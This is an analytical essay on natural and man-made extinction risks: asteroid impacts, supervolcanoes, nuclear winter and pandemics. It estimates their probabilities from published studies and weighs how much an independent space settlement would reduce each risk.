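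The blast, fireball and giant waves would have killed most animals in the region, but dinosaurs also died out on the far side of the planet. The impact threw molten and vaporised rock above the atmosphere, which fell back around the world over the next few hours. The falling droplets heated the air enough to start fires in at least some places. Researchers still disagree about how much of the world's forest burned.

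After the Chicxulub impact, fine dust, soot from fires and a haze formed from sulphur in the rock blocked the sunlight. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, note that the dust alone could in some cases cause a mass extinction by stopping photosynthesis. In climate models of Chicxulub, plants cannot grow for anything from a few months to about two years, and the cold lasts much longer. Such models are hard to check because a full test would require another large impact.

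About three quarters of all species disappeared, including every dinosaur except some birds. Apart from crocodiles and their relatives, almost no land animal heavier than about 25 kilograms survived, but small mammals, turtles and frogs did. Many of the survivors sheltered in burrows or fresh water and ate insects, seeds or rotting matter, so they could live for a time without fresh plant growth.

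### Whether people would survive another Chicxulub

Humans are above the 25-kilogram line, but they can store food, burn fuel and dig shelters, and they live on every continent. Food stocks that would last everyone for three months would last one person in a hundred for 25 years, if the survivors could protect the food, and people can make some foods without sunlight. If only one person in a million survived, about 8,000 people would be left, which is more than the 5,000 below which the organisers of the forecasting tournament counted humanity as extinct.

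In *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, Salotti (2022) judged that a 10-kilometre asteroid could threaten large populations but would leave safe places on Earth. His benchmark for human extinction is a body 100 kilometres across, with a thousand times the energy of the smaller one. Hot rock vapour would envelop the planet, part of the ocean would boil away, and temperatures would rise by up to several hundred degrees before centuries of winter set in. Even then, Salotti rates extinction as highly probable rather than certain, because some people might survive in very large underground shelters. These would need power without sunlight, a way to shed heat into scorching surroundings, and the industry to make their own spare parts.

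Ord is less confident about the smaller impact and treats another Chicxulub as a threat to the species. Early humans survived the Eltanin impact about two million years ago, according to *the map of impact risks and asteroid defense*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. This is little evidence that humans would survive another Chicxulub, because the Eltanin body was only 1 to 4 kilometres across. At the same speed and density, it had at most about 6% of the Chicxulub impactor's energy. Extinction becomes likely at some diameter between 10 and 100 kilometres, but nobody knows which.

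### How often they come, and how many astronomers have found

The rate of impacts is the number of asteroids near Earth times the chance that any one of them hits in a given year. *NEOMOD 2* (2023), a model based on ten years of observations by the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona, includes a figure of about 1.5 in a billion for that chance. For the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than D kilometres, Salotti uses the formula

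**N = 1,148 × D^(−2.354)**

This gives 1,148 asteroids over 1 kilometre and about five over 10 kilometres. Together the two sources imply that an asteroid over 1 kilometre hits Earth every 580,000 years on average, and one over 10 kilometres every 130 million years.

Nugent and colleagues simulated the orbits of five million asteroids larger than 140 metres over 150 years, and three hit Earth. Scaled to the real population, that is about 9 impacts in 100,000 years. Three hits is a very small sample, but the estimate is fairly close to the 4 impacts in 100,000 years given by other recent studies.

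| Diameter of at least | Average time between impacts | Chance per century | Share of near-Earth asteroids found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 metres | 11,000 to 25,000 years | 0.4% to 0.9% | about half |
| 1 kilometre | about 600,000 years | 1 in 6,000 | about 95% |
| 10 kilometres | about 130 million years | 1 in 1.3 million | probably all |
| 100 kilometres | roughly 3 to 30 billion years | 1 in 30 million to 1 in 300 million | none near Earth now |

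The last row rests on extrapolation from smaller asteroids and from lunar craters, most of them very old.

Other estimates for the 10-kilometre class are similar. Beckstead, Singer and Wage, in an essay on threats to humanity's survival, put the chance of an extinction-sized asteroid this century at around one in a million. *The map of impact risks* gives 1 in 300,000 because it dates the last such impact to 35 million years ago, but a single interval is poor evidence for the average time between impacts.

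These are long-run averages, and for the coming century they are probably too high, because astronomers know where most of the large asteroids are. Salotti lists four near-Earth asteroids over 10 kilometres across (Ganymed, Don Quixote, Eros and Eric), close to the five his formula predicts. None of them crosses Earth's orbit at present. According to Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?*, the largest asteroid with any known chance of hitting Earth is 1950 DA, which is 1.3 kilometres across. A 2022 analysis by the European Space Agency (ESA) gave it a 1 in 50,000 chance of striking in March 2880.

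### Why comets are harder to rule out

A near-Earth asteroid comes round every few years, so a long enough survey will eventually find it. A long-period comet takes more than 200 years to complete an orbit, and often hundreds of thousands. It spends nearly all that time far beyond the planets, too dark and distant to see, so no catalogue can rule out the arrival of one in the next century.

Long-period comets seldom hit Earth. According to figures Salotti collects, about one wider than a kilometre passes inside Earth's orbit each year, and each has a 2.4 in a billion chance of hitting Earth. This implies one impact every 400 million years or so, making such impacts several hundred times rarer than those by asteroids of the same size. For comets over 100 kilometres wide, he puts the risk at 2.2 × 10⁻¹² a century, or 1 in 450 billion. He warns that his results could be wrong by a factor of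 ten or a hundred, but even a risk a hundred times higher would be only 1 in 4.5 billion a century.

Salotti thinks a giant comet would arrive within six years of its discovery, however early astronomers spotted it. He seems to assume that it travels the whole way at the speed it reaches near Earth, but comets move much more slowly when they are far from the Sun. A comet first seen at Saturn's distance would arrive in a little over two years, while one first seen at Neptune's distance would take about twelve. Better telescopes could give more warning than he allows, though still far too little to build an independent settlement from nothing.

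### A test of the warning system

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The chance of impact passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations space office its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The chance of an Earth impact rose above 3% before falling sharply, and the chance of a Moon impact later reached 4.3% (Parolari, *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032*, 2026).

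When a newly discovered asteroid might hit Earth, the estimated odds of impact normally rise and then fall sharply. Early observations leave a wide band of possible positions on the day of closest approach, with Earth somewhere inside it. As further observations narrow the band, Earth takes up more of it and the odds go up. In most cases the band eventually narrows until Earth is outside it, and the odds drop to nothing.

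By spring 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 was too faint for ground telescopes, and it would stay so until 2028. The James Webb Space Telescope found it again in February 2026, when it was about one twenty-fifth as bright as the faintest objects ground telescopes can detect. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) used these images to reduce the uncertainty by a factor of more than thirty. The asteroid will miss the centre of the Moon by about 22,900 kilometres in 2032, and it cannot hit Earth in the next hundred years.

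The episode went well, but it was a test with a small object. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives a diameter of 61 metres, large enough to wreck a city. De Wit and colleagues expect new surveys to find many more asteroids of this kind, which fade from view before astronomers can determine their paths. A 10-kilometre asteroid would be far easier to track because it reflects more than 20,000 times as much light at the same distance.

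The catalogue is less complete for smaller asteroids, and it has a large gap even among those big enough to devastate a region. Congress told NASA to find 90% of asteroids over 140 metres by 2020, but astronomers have found only about half. NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat, which lets it find dark ones that reflect little light. In October NASA (2026) announced that the telescope's sunshade, its largest component, was ready. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, 2023) estimates that the catalogue will be about 76% complete after the telescope's five-year survey.

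### What DART and Hera have shown about deflection

On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 metres across that circles a larger one called Didymos. NASA's minimum goal was to cut the time of each orbit by 73 seconds, and the crash cut it by 33 minutes. Rock thrown backwards off the surface added to the push.

ESA's Hera spacecraft has now reached Dimorphos and its companion asteroid to inspect the damage from NASA's DART impact. *First Close-Up Images of Asteroid Struck by NASA Reveal a Giant Crater* (Starr, 2026) describes a crater the size of a sports stadium spanning one face of Dimorphos. The asteroid is tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres wide orbit the two asteroids. Elsewhere on the surface, individual boulders are still where they were before the impact. Because Dimorphos is a loose pile of rubble, simulations had suggested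 that DART might reshape it without leaving a distinct crater, but the impact both reshaped it and left a crater. This result is useful for planning a real deflection, because the strength of the push depends on how much rock flies off.

The 33 minutes correspond to a change in speed of 2.6 millimetres a second. In a lone asteroid of the same size, that change would alter the time it takes to orbit the Sun, so the asteroid would drift from its original path at about three times the change in speed, or 250 kilometres a year. Earth's radius is 6,400 kilometres, so an asteroid heading for the centre of the planet would have to be pushed about 26 years before impact. Using several spacecraft could shorten that time.

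This method is useless against the asteroids that could end humanity because they are too massive. A 10-kilometre asteroid weighs about 290,000 times as much as Dimorphos, and the same blow would shift it by less than a metre a year. The serious proposals for bodies that large involve nuclear explosives. *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?* reports a calculation by the physicists Philip Lubin and Alexander Cohen that six months' warning and an arsenal of nuclear penetrators would be enough to break an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs into harmless pebbles. Nobody has tested the penetrators. For less warning or a larger asteroid, Lubin and Cohen jokingly suggest partying, perhaps on Mars or the Moon. Salotti thinks any attempt to deflect a 100-kilometre body would be unlikely to succeed.

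### The deflection dilemma

In a 1994 *Nature* commentary, *Dangers of Asteroid Deflection*, Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro objected to arsenals for deflecting asteroids because anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course can also push a harmless one onto one. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan compared the danger to the story of Camarina, an ancient Sicilian city whose people drained a marsh because they thought it caused disease. An enemy army then crossed the dry ground and destroyed them.

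The objection that a deflection system could be misused is stronger than it may look, because asteroids pass near Earth much more often than they hit it. A state that could shift an asteroid's path by ten times Earth's radius could choose among all those that pass within that distance, roughly a hundred times as many as would hit Earth unaided. The natural risk is also very low. With 95% of kilometre-sized asteroids found, the chance that an undiscovered one hits Earth this century is about 1 in 120,000. A deflection system kept ready all century would do more harm than good if the chance of someone misusing it to cause a comparable impact were higher than that.

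An asteroid would be a poor weapon for a government that wants to win a war. It would take years or decades to arrive, and astronomers everywhere could see it coming and perhaps deflect it. Hitting a particular country takes far more precision than making an asteroid miss the planet, and any state able to do it could already destroy its enemies with missiles in half an hour. These arguments don't cover a group that wants to kill everyone, or a mistake by a company moving an asteroid to mine it.

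Sagan and Ostro proposed searching first and building deflection systems only once there was something to deflect. Waiting adds little risk for asteroids, since a good catalogue should give decades of warning. Telescopes cannot move an asteroid, and a spacecraft like DART can barely move the most dangerous ones, so neither is much use for aiming one at Earth. Comets are harder because the nuclear explosives Sagan and Ostro feared would have to be ready in advance for a plan to work with six months' warning.

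### How much a settlement would add

An independent settlement would almost certainly survive an impact on Earth. Nick D and Rob S (2019), in *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, a debate between a supporter of space settlements and a supporter of shelters on Earth, credit settlements with "near complete protection" from asteroid strikes. Settlers would face impacts too. The Moon has no air to burn up small bodies, and 2024 YR4 could have opened a crater a kilometre wide there. But one asteroid cannot hit both Earth and Mars, and two separate disasters within a few years would be extremely unlikely. The most likely shared impact risk is a collision in the asteroid belt that sends many large fragments inward, which Salotti mentions as a source of error in his estimates.

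So q can be high, but P is small. One impact by a 10-kilometre object every 100 million years is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per century, so a settlement can remove very little risk. The figures below start with a q of 0.9, and each row adds a less favourable assumption.

| Assumption | Extinction risk removed this century |
|---|---|
| Every such impact kills everyone on Earth, and the settlement is ready now | 1 in 1.1 million |
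| The settlement is ready after 60 years | 1 in 2.8 million |
| Only one such impact in ten kills everyone on Earth | 1 in 28 million |
| Surveys have already ruled out nine tenths of the danger | 1 in 280 million |

The last two assumptions are guesses, though neither seems extreme. Cheaper measures can also reduce the same small risk. DART cost about $325 million, less than a tenth of what SpaceX invested in its space business in 2025, and better surveys would protect cities as well as the species.

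Sagan was right that a civilisation confined to one planet will eventually meet a large asteroid. Over a billion years it should expect about ten like the one at Chicxulub. This is a good reason to settle other worlds eventually, but a weak one for starting now, because each century of delay adds at most about one in a million to the risk of extinction. Salotti also points out that asteroids big enough to threaten extinction would probably be visible centuries ahead. He thinks that with at least a century's notice, people could build an autonomous settlement on Mars before the impact and have time to correct their mistakes with help from Earth. The ability to settle Mars after a warning is therefore nearly as useful against asteroids as an existing settlement, and only a comet would require the settlement to exist beforehand.

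## Supervolcanoes and nuclear war

A supervolcano or a nuclear war could darken the sky much as a large asteroid would, and either is far more likely this century. Most deaths would come from hunger, so the chance of extinction depends largely on how long the darkness lasts and what people can eat in the meantime.

### From a dark sky to famine

Rain washes smoke and dust out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 17 kilometres up, has almost no rain and little vertical mixing, so fine particles can stay there for years. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, winds spread the particles around the world and less sunlight reaches the ground. The land then cools quickly and the sea more slowly, rainfall patterns change within about two weeks, and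 crops fail in countries far from the disaster.

Volcanoes cool the planet mainly through sulphur. Most of the ash soon falls to the ground, but sulphur dioxide gas turns into tiny sulphuric acid droplets, which reflect sunlight into space. *Reconstructing the plinian and co-ignimbrite sources of large volcanic eruptions*, a study of a giant eruption near Naples about 39,000 years ago, gives the droplet cloud a decay time of about one year, so 37% remains after one year, 14% after two and 5% after three. That eruption probably cooled the world by 1 to 2°C, and eastern Europe and northern Asia by 6 to 9°C.

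Burning cities would produce soot, which absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. The warm air rises and carries the soot higher, so it stays up longer than sulphur.

| | Supervolcanic eruption | Large nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| What blocks the light | Sulphuric acid droplets | Soot |
| Time in the stratosphere | Mostly gone after two or three years | Many years |
| Cooling | A few years | More than ten years, worst in the first few |
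| Poor harvests | One to several years | More than five years |

Harvests can fail even when plants still have plenty of light to grow. Cold delays ripening until the autumn frosts kill the crop, and weakens the monsoons that water much of Asia's rice. After the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in 1815, farmers in New England sold animals they could not feed, and people ate fish they had thought unpalatable. Famine would come later than the cold, because people would first eat stored food.

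### How often supervolcanoes erupt

Volcanologists measure the size of an eruption by the mass of material it throws out:

**magnitude = log₁₀(mass in kilograms) − 7**

A supervolcanic eruption is one of at least magnitude 8, meaning it ejects at least 1,000 billion tonnes of material. Each step up the magnitude scale means ten times as much material.

Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, estimated that a supereruption happens every 17,000 years on average. They started with 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years, but many older eruptions were missing, and volcanologists had often rounded magnitudes to whole numbers. So they kept only the periods in which the record looked complete, which for most sizes meant roughly the last 2,000 years, and allowed for missing eruptions among the very largest.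 The estimated interval is much shorter than earlier estimates, but it is uncertain, with a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000 years.

An average wait of 17,000 years gives a chance of 1 − e^(−100/17,000), or about 0.6%, in any century, with a range of 0.2% to 1.9%. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcano at 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. If both figures are right, about one such eruption in 60 would be existential, with a range of one in 20 to one in 190. The superforecasters were more optimistic. Even if volcanoes accounted for all of their estimate for natural causes other than disease, fewer than one eruption in a hundred would cause extinction.

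Human survival so far is consistent with all these figures. Over 200,000 years, people should have lived through about twelve supervolcanic eruptions. If each had a one in three chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all twelve would have been under 1%. If each had a one in 60 chance, it would have been 82%. Survival is therefore good evidence that most such eruptions don't cause human extinction, but we can't use it to tell a risk of one in 60 from one in 6,000.

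### What happened after Toba

The most useful case is Toba, a volcano on the Indonesian island of Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago. The eruption had a magnitude of 9.1 and threw out more than twelve times the minimum amount of material for a supervolcanic eruption. In the 1990s the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose and others proposed that the volcanic winter that followed nearly wiped out humanity, leaving perhaps 3,000 to 10,000 people. This would explain why living humans are genetically so alike, as if they all descended from a small group.

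Archaeological evidence has weakened the bottleneck hypothesis. At Shinfa-Metema 1, a site in the lowlands of north-west Ethiopia, archaeologists found that people had lived through the eruption. UT Austin's *Surviving a Volcanic Supereruption May Have Facilitated Human Dispersal Out of Africa* attributes their survival to flexible behaviour. Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that they caught fish trapped in water holes when the rivers shrank, then returned to hunting mammals when the rains came back a few years later. In India, much closer to the volcano, *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reports stone tools from before and after the eruption. A 2018 study of sites on the South African coast concluded that people there had thrived.

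Evidence about the climate supports the same conclusion. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, studied mud from Lake Chala in eastern Africa, where a dark layer and a light layer settle each year. They found an unusually thick layer of diatoms just above a 0.3-millimetre-thick band of volcanic glass from Toba. These algae bloom there when cool, dry weather stirs the lake. By the third year, judging from the layers, the lake was no longer mixing so deeply. They concluded that the eruption brought modest cooling and a severe drought lasting less than two years.

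Evidence from one lake near the equator cannot show how cold Siberia became. Estimates of the sulphur Toba released range from 100 million to 9 billion tonnes, and the results of climate models depend heavily on that figure. But cooling increases more slowly than the amount of sulphur, because a dense cloud forms larger droplets that fall sooner and reflect less light per tonne. The timing of the eruptions may also matter. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity* divides the main phase into six eruptions over some 10,000 years, although it still treats a volcanic winter as likely.

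Migration out of Africa explains the genetic similarity among living people better than a crash after Toba does. Diversity falls steadily with distance from Africa, as it should if small groups repeatedly split off and moved on. A short crash would have barely reduced diversity, since a population with N breeding adults loses only about 1/(2N) of its genetic diversity in each generation. Even if Toba had left just 1,000 breeding adults for ten generations, the loss would have been about 0.5%. Genetic data therefore can't rule out a brief crash, and the case against one depends mainly on the archaeology.

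The Toba eruption is better evidence about the risk of extinction than about how many people a similar eruption would kill today. Small bands of hunters could move and change their diet, while most people now depend on a few grain crops and on trade. A similar eruption could therefore kill far more people than Toba did, although far more could also survive because the population is much larger.

### Preventing or softening an eruption

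Nobody can stop a supervolcano from erupting. Brian Wilcox, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told the BBC in 2017 that drilling into the hot rock beneath Yellowstone and pumping water through it could draw off heat and generate electricity. He put the cost at about $3.5 billion. But cooling the magma would take tens of thousands of years, drilling in the wrong place might trigger an eruption, and the next supervolcano to erupt may well not be Yellowstone.

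*Interventions that may prevent or mollify supervolcanic eruptions* (David Denkenberger and Robert Blair, 2018) lists 64 possible measures, from venting magma and piling weight on the rock above it to removing particles from the air after an eruption. Its rankings rely on rough calculations, and nobody has tried any of the measures on a supervolcano. *Huge volcanic eruptions: time to prepare* (Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani, 2022) raises the possibility of releasing short-lived warming gases to offset the cold. One advantage is that people would need to act only after an eruption, but the gases would not restore the lost sunlight. For now, better monitoring and emergency food are much more realistic.

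### Nuclear winter and its death toll

When Halle argued in 1980 that settlers in space could outlive a nuclear war, researchers had not yet modelled how burning cities might affect the climate. Over the next few years they began to, and warned of twilight at noon and frost in summer. Later studies in the 1980s moderated the most extreme predictions but still found catastrophic cooling. Interest revived in 2007, when several of the same scientists studied the effects of smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan.

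The best-known recent estimates of deaths from nuclear war come from a team led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. The team's worst case put five billion people on the brink of death, according to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*. The team modeled how different amounts of soot would change the weather, how that weather would affect crops and fisheries, and how many people each country could then feed. These are four of the team's six scenarios.

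| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons exploded over cities | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

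The first three scenarios describe a war between India and Pakistan. The last describes the United States and its allies at war with Russia, with China also under attack. In that last scenario, the air over the world's farmland cools by up to 14.8°C, and the main crops yield about 90% fewer calories in the third and fourth years. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C colder than now during the last ice age.

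The famine figures assume that international trade stops, that people eat half the grain now fed to animals, and that each country feeds as many people as it can and gives everyone else nothing. Sharing the food would save many lives. In the 47-million-tonne case, the world could still grow enough for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing and divided the food evenly. The model leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would worsen the famine, as well as new crops and emergency foods, which would ease it.

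Nuclear war would also damage the ozone layer, and a small war could damage it as much as a large one. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, describes climate models in which soot from the tropics does more damage than a larger amount from farther north. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even this regional war would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. Those deaths would barely affect the chance of extinction. Ultraviolet damage to crops and sea life is more worrying because it would add to the harm from the cold.

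### The dispute over soot

Scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put there. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) describes a split between university and civilian government scientists, who tend to expect severe cooling, and scientists at the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories, which design American nuclear weapons. In 2018 a Los Alamos team simulated the fires from a small India–Pakistan war and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Critics replied that the team had modelled a sparsely built suburb with too little fuel for a firestorm.

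Ross suspects that institutional interests play a role, because a severe nuclear winter would make even a successful first strike suicidal for the attacker. He also accepts that some of the laboratories' criticism has merit. Motives are a good reason to want independent checks, but they aren't evidence about how high the smoke would rise.

Forest fires offer a partial test of nuclear winter models. Smoke from large fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and lifted it further, as the models predict. But this smoke contained at most 20,000 tonnes of soot. Even the smallest war in the table involves 250 times as much, and forests burn differently from concrete cities.

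The National Academies did not settle the question. Their committee ran no models of its own, left out radioactive fallout and proposed four scenarios for others to study, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. The largest has fewer than half as many weapons as Xia's worst case. The committee thought a country was more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. It found especially large uncertainties in how cities burn and how societies would respond. When they launched the report, the Academies urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

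Brian Toon, one of the scientists who first proposed nuclear winter, still takes the extreme cases seriously. In the summary of his October lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), he says estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to "Earth's population". He thinks explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people and the failure of farming ten times as many. He points out that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings and that no US agency has a research programme on the subject. A United Nations scientific panel was still at work when Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) appeared in November, and is due to report in 2027.

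Which side of this dispute is right matters greatly for the number of deaths but less for the risk of extinction, because many people survive even in the pessimists' worst case.

### Why people would probably survive a nuclear war

In the worst case modeled by Xia's team, about 1.4 billion of an assumed 6.7 billion people would still have food at the end of the second year. Many of them would be in the southern hemisphere, because most of the likely targets are in the north, slightly less soot reaches the south, and heat stored in the southern oceans keeps nearby land from cooling as much. In the model, Australia can still feed its people, because its wheat harvest holds up and wheat would supply almost half of its calories once trade stopped. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries.

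These countries would still have to manage without imported fuel, medicines and spare parts, and large numbers of refugees might arrive. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could cause food, water and power supplies to fail far from any explosion. But a country can lose its electricity and most of its trade and still have survivors. Extinction would require every remaining group to die out, including farmers and fishing communities with little need for imports.

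Luke Oman, an atmospheric scientist who had helped to model the 150-million-tonne case, gave a rare numerical estimate in a 2012 interview with the researcher Carl Shulman. He put the chance that such a winter would kill everyone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. He based this partly on people having survived Toba, which he took to have caused a similar climate shock. That comparison now looks weaker, because Toba may have cooled the world only modestly and briefly. The harvests that would survive in the south are stronger evidence that some people would live through a ten-year winter.

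### Food that needs little or no sunlight

Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group that looks for ways to feed people when ordinary farming fails. Some of its proposals need no sunlight, such as growing mushrooms on dead wood, turning plant fibre into sugar in factories, and raising edible bacteria on natural gas or hydrogen. ALLFED researchers have estimated that bacteria fed on natural gas could supply around a tenth of the world's protein needs after a year of emergency construction, and all of them after roughly three to five years.

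Seaweed needs much less light than wheat. In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War*, Florian Jehn and colleagues (2024) simulated its growth in the 150-million-tonne case. They found that tropical farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand within 9 to 14 months. Growth improved as the war became more severe, because colder surface water mixes more with deeper water, which brings up nutrients. Much of the crop would have to go to animals or into fuel, since people who eat a lot of seaweed get too much iodine.

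These figures show what might be possible with a fast and well-organised effort. The main limit on seaweed is how quickly people can build farms, which takes rope, boats and working ports. The estimates are more believable for a supervolcano than for a nuclear war, because an eruption would leave most of the world's factories standing, while a war would destroy much of the industry needed. The world has also done little to prepare, as Jehn argues in *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*. However, preventing extinction would take far less than feeding everyone.

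### Whether a settlement would outlast the disaster on Earth

A supervolcano on Earth would do little harm to an independent settlement. *Security Among The Stars*, a 2022 essay on settlement and existential risk, lists such eruptions among the dangers that spreading to other planets would immediately reduce. Using Ord's estimate, a settlement that is ready after 60 years and then has a q of 0.9 would remove a 1 in 28,000 risk this century, a hundred times what it would remove for asteroids. If extinction makes up only a tenth of Ord's figure, the benefit falls to 1 in 280,000, and on Pamlin and Armstrong's much lower estimate it is about 1 in 9 million. A supervolcano would also give far less warning than an asteroid, so nobody could count on building the settlement after the danger became clear.

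Nuclear war is more dangerous to a settlement because it could cut off supplies from Earth for decades. If a Mars settlement could not make replacements and lost 6% of its equipment a year, the rate inferred earlier from Turyshev's figures, it would have 54% left after ten years and 29% after twenty. It would probably fail much sooner, when some essential part ran out. Until its readiness date, a settlement would therefore be in more danger from a nuclear war than New Zealand would be.

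A settlement might also come under attack. SpaceX launches satellites for the American military, so its launch sites would be obvious targets, and a lunar city that built satellites might be one too. A missile could reach the Moon in a few days. Mars is safer, since a missile would have to wait for a launch window and then travel for months, by which time the war would probably be over. Sabotage or fighting among settlers from rival countries could also damage a settlement in either place. These risks lower q, though it could still be fairly high for an independent settlement on Mars.

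The value of the hedge then depends mostly on P, and estimates of P differ widely. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 0.074%, or about 1 in 1,350. Even if every nuclear catastrophe in their 4% estimate caused the winter that Oman had in mind, his odds would put the chance of extinction between 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 2.5 million, which is the most risk that a perfect settlement, ready today, could remove. Some of the gap may reflect dangers that Oman was not asked about, such as larger future arsenals or the use of biological weapons in the same war.

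## Natural and engineered pandemics

Two features of pandemics favour a space settlement as a hedge. A disease could kill billions of people without darkening the sky, ruining the soil or destroying factories, and it can reach another world only aboard a spacecraft.

### Why a natural disease leaves survivors

To end humanity, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), who review possible causes in *Extinction of the human species*, know of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic alone to do this.

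A disease that kills quickly has less time to spread, which is one obstacle to a pandemic causing extinction. If each patient infects one person every two days, a patient who stays active for ten days infects five people, while one who dies after two days infects only one. Milder strains therefore tend to spread further. The myxoma virus that Australia released to control rabbits in 1950 killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years the most common strains killed 70 to 95%, and the rabbits were evolving resistance. But a germ that spreads before its victims feel ill can kill them later with little effect on its spread, and rabies can kill nearly every person who develops symptoms because it depends on dogs and bats for its survival.

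Epidemics also tend to run out of people to infect before they reach everyone. In the simplest model, if each early case infects R others, the share of people who are never infected, s, satisfies

**s = e^(−R(1 − s))**

With an R of 3, about 6% of people escape, or almost 500 million. With an R of 10, about 375,000 do. Measles has an R of around 15, which would leave only about 2,500, below the forecasting tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. But the model assumes that people mix at random, are equally vulnerable and never try to avoid infection. In reality people hide, and some live in remote villages, on submarines or at Antarctic stations. (The model also assumes that contacts become rarer as people die. If survivors kept crowding together, fewer would escape.)

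People also differ in their immunity. About 1% of people of northern European descent carry two copies of a mutation that protects them from most strains of HIV. The worst known epidemics were in the Americas after 1492. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one estimate that disease killed 90% of the indigenous population. Millions still survived, even though conquest and hunger added to the deaths.

Disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. One of the clearest examples is a rat native to Christmas Island, which died out soon after rats from ships brought a parasite ashore around 1900. The species had no population elsewhere.

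### What human history can rule out

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the age of our species to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including unknown ones. If the yearly chance of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, they would have had a one in ten chance. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the same one-in-ten standard gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 a century for natural pandemics is most of that limit, and the superforecasters' estimate is about a sixth of it.

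Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors also tested how much it matters that only survivors can make this calculation, by modelling how long a species takes to develop science. If science develops by chance, however rarely, the strictest limit rises by only about a fifth. This is because a species facing a high risk of extinction would usually develop science early or not at all, so its scientists would look back on a short past. The evidence becomes worthless only if science always takes close to 200,000 years, which they find implausible.

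The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. Natural disease may have become more dangerous, because an aircraft can now carry a germ from one village to every continent within days. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that for the extinction risk from natural disease to be 1 in 1,000 a year, modern conditions must have multiplied it by at least 14, and perhaps by 870. That seems like a large increase, given that modern conditions also include vaccines and hospitals. But the method doesn't apply to engineered germs, because our ancestors never faced any.

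### How an engineered pathogen could differ

Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill. A weapon's designer could aim for a combination of traits that would soon disappear in nature, or release several pathogens in many places at once. Engineered pathogens would still evolve after release, quite possibly into something milder, and isolated groups would still be hard to reach.

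The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. Small groups have also tried to make such weapons, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which failed to produce a working anthrax weapon in the 1990s before it turned to nerve gas. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe two scenarios for the collapse of civilisation. In a "wildfire" pandemic, so many workers die or stay at home that food, water and power fail. In a "stealth" pandemic, an agent with a long incubation time infects most of humanity before anyone falls ill.

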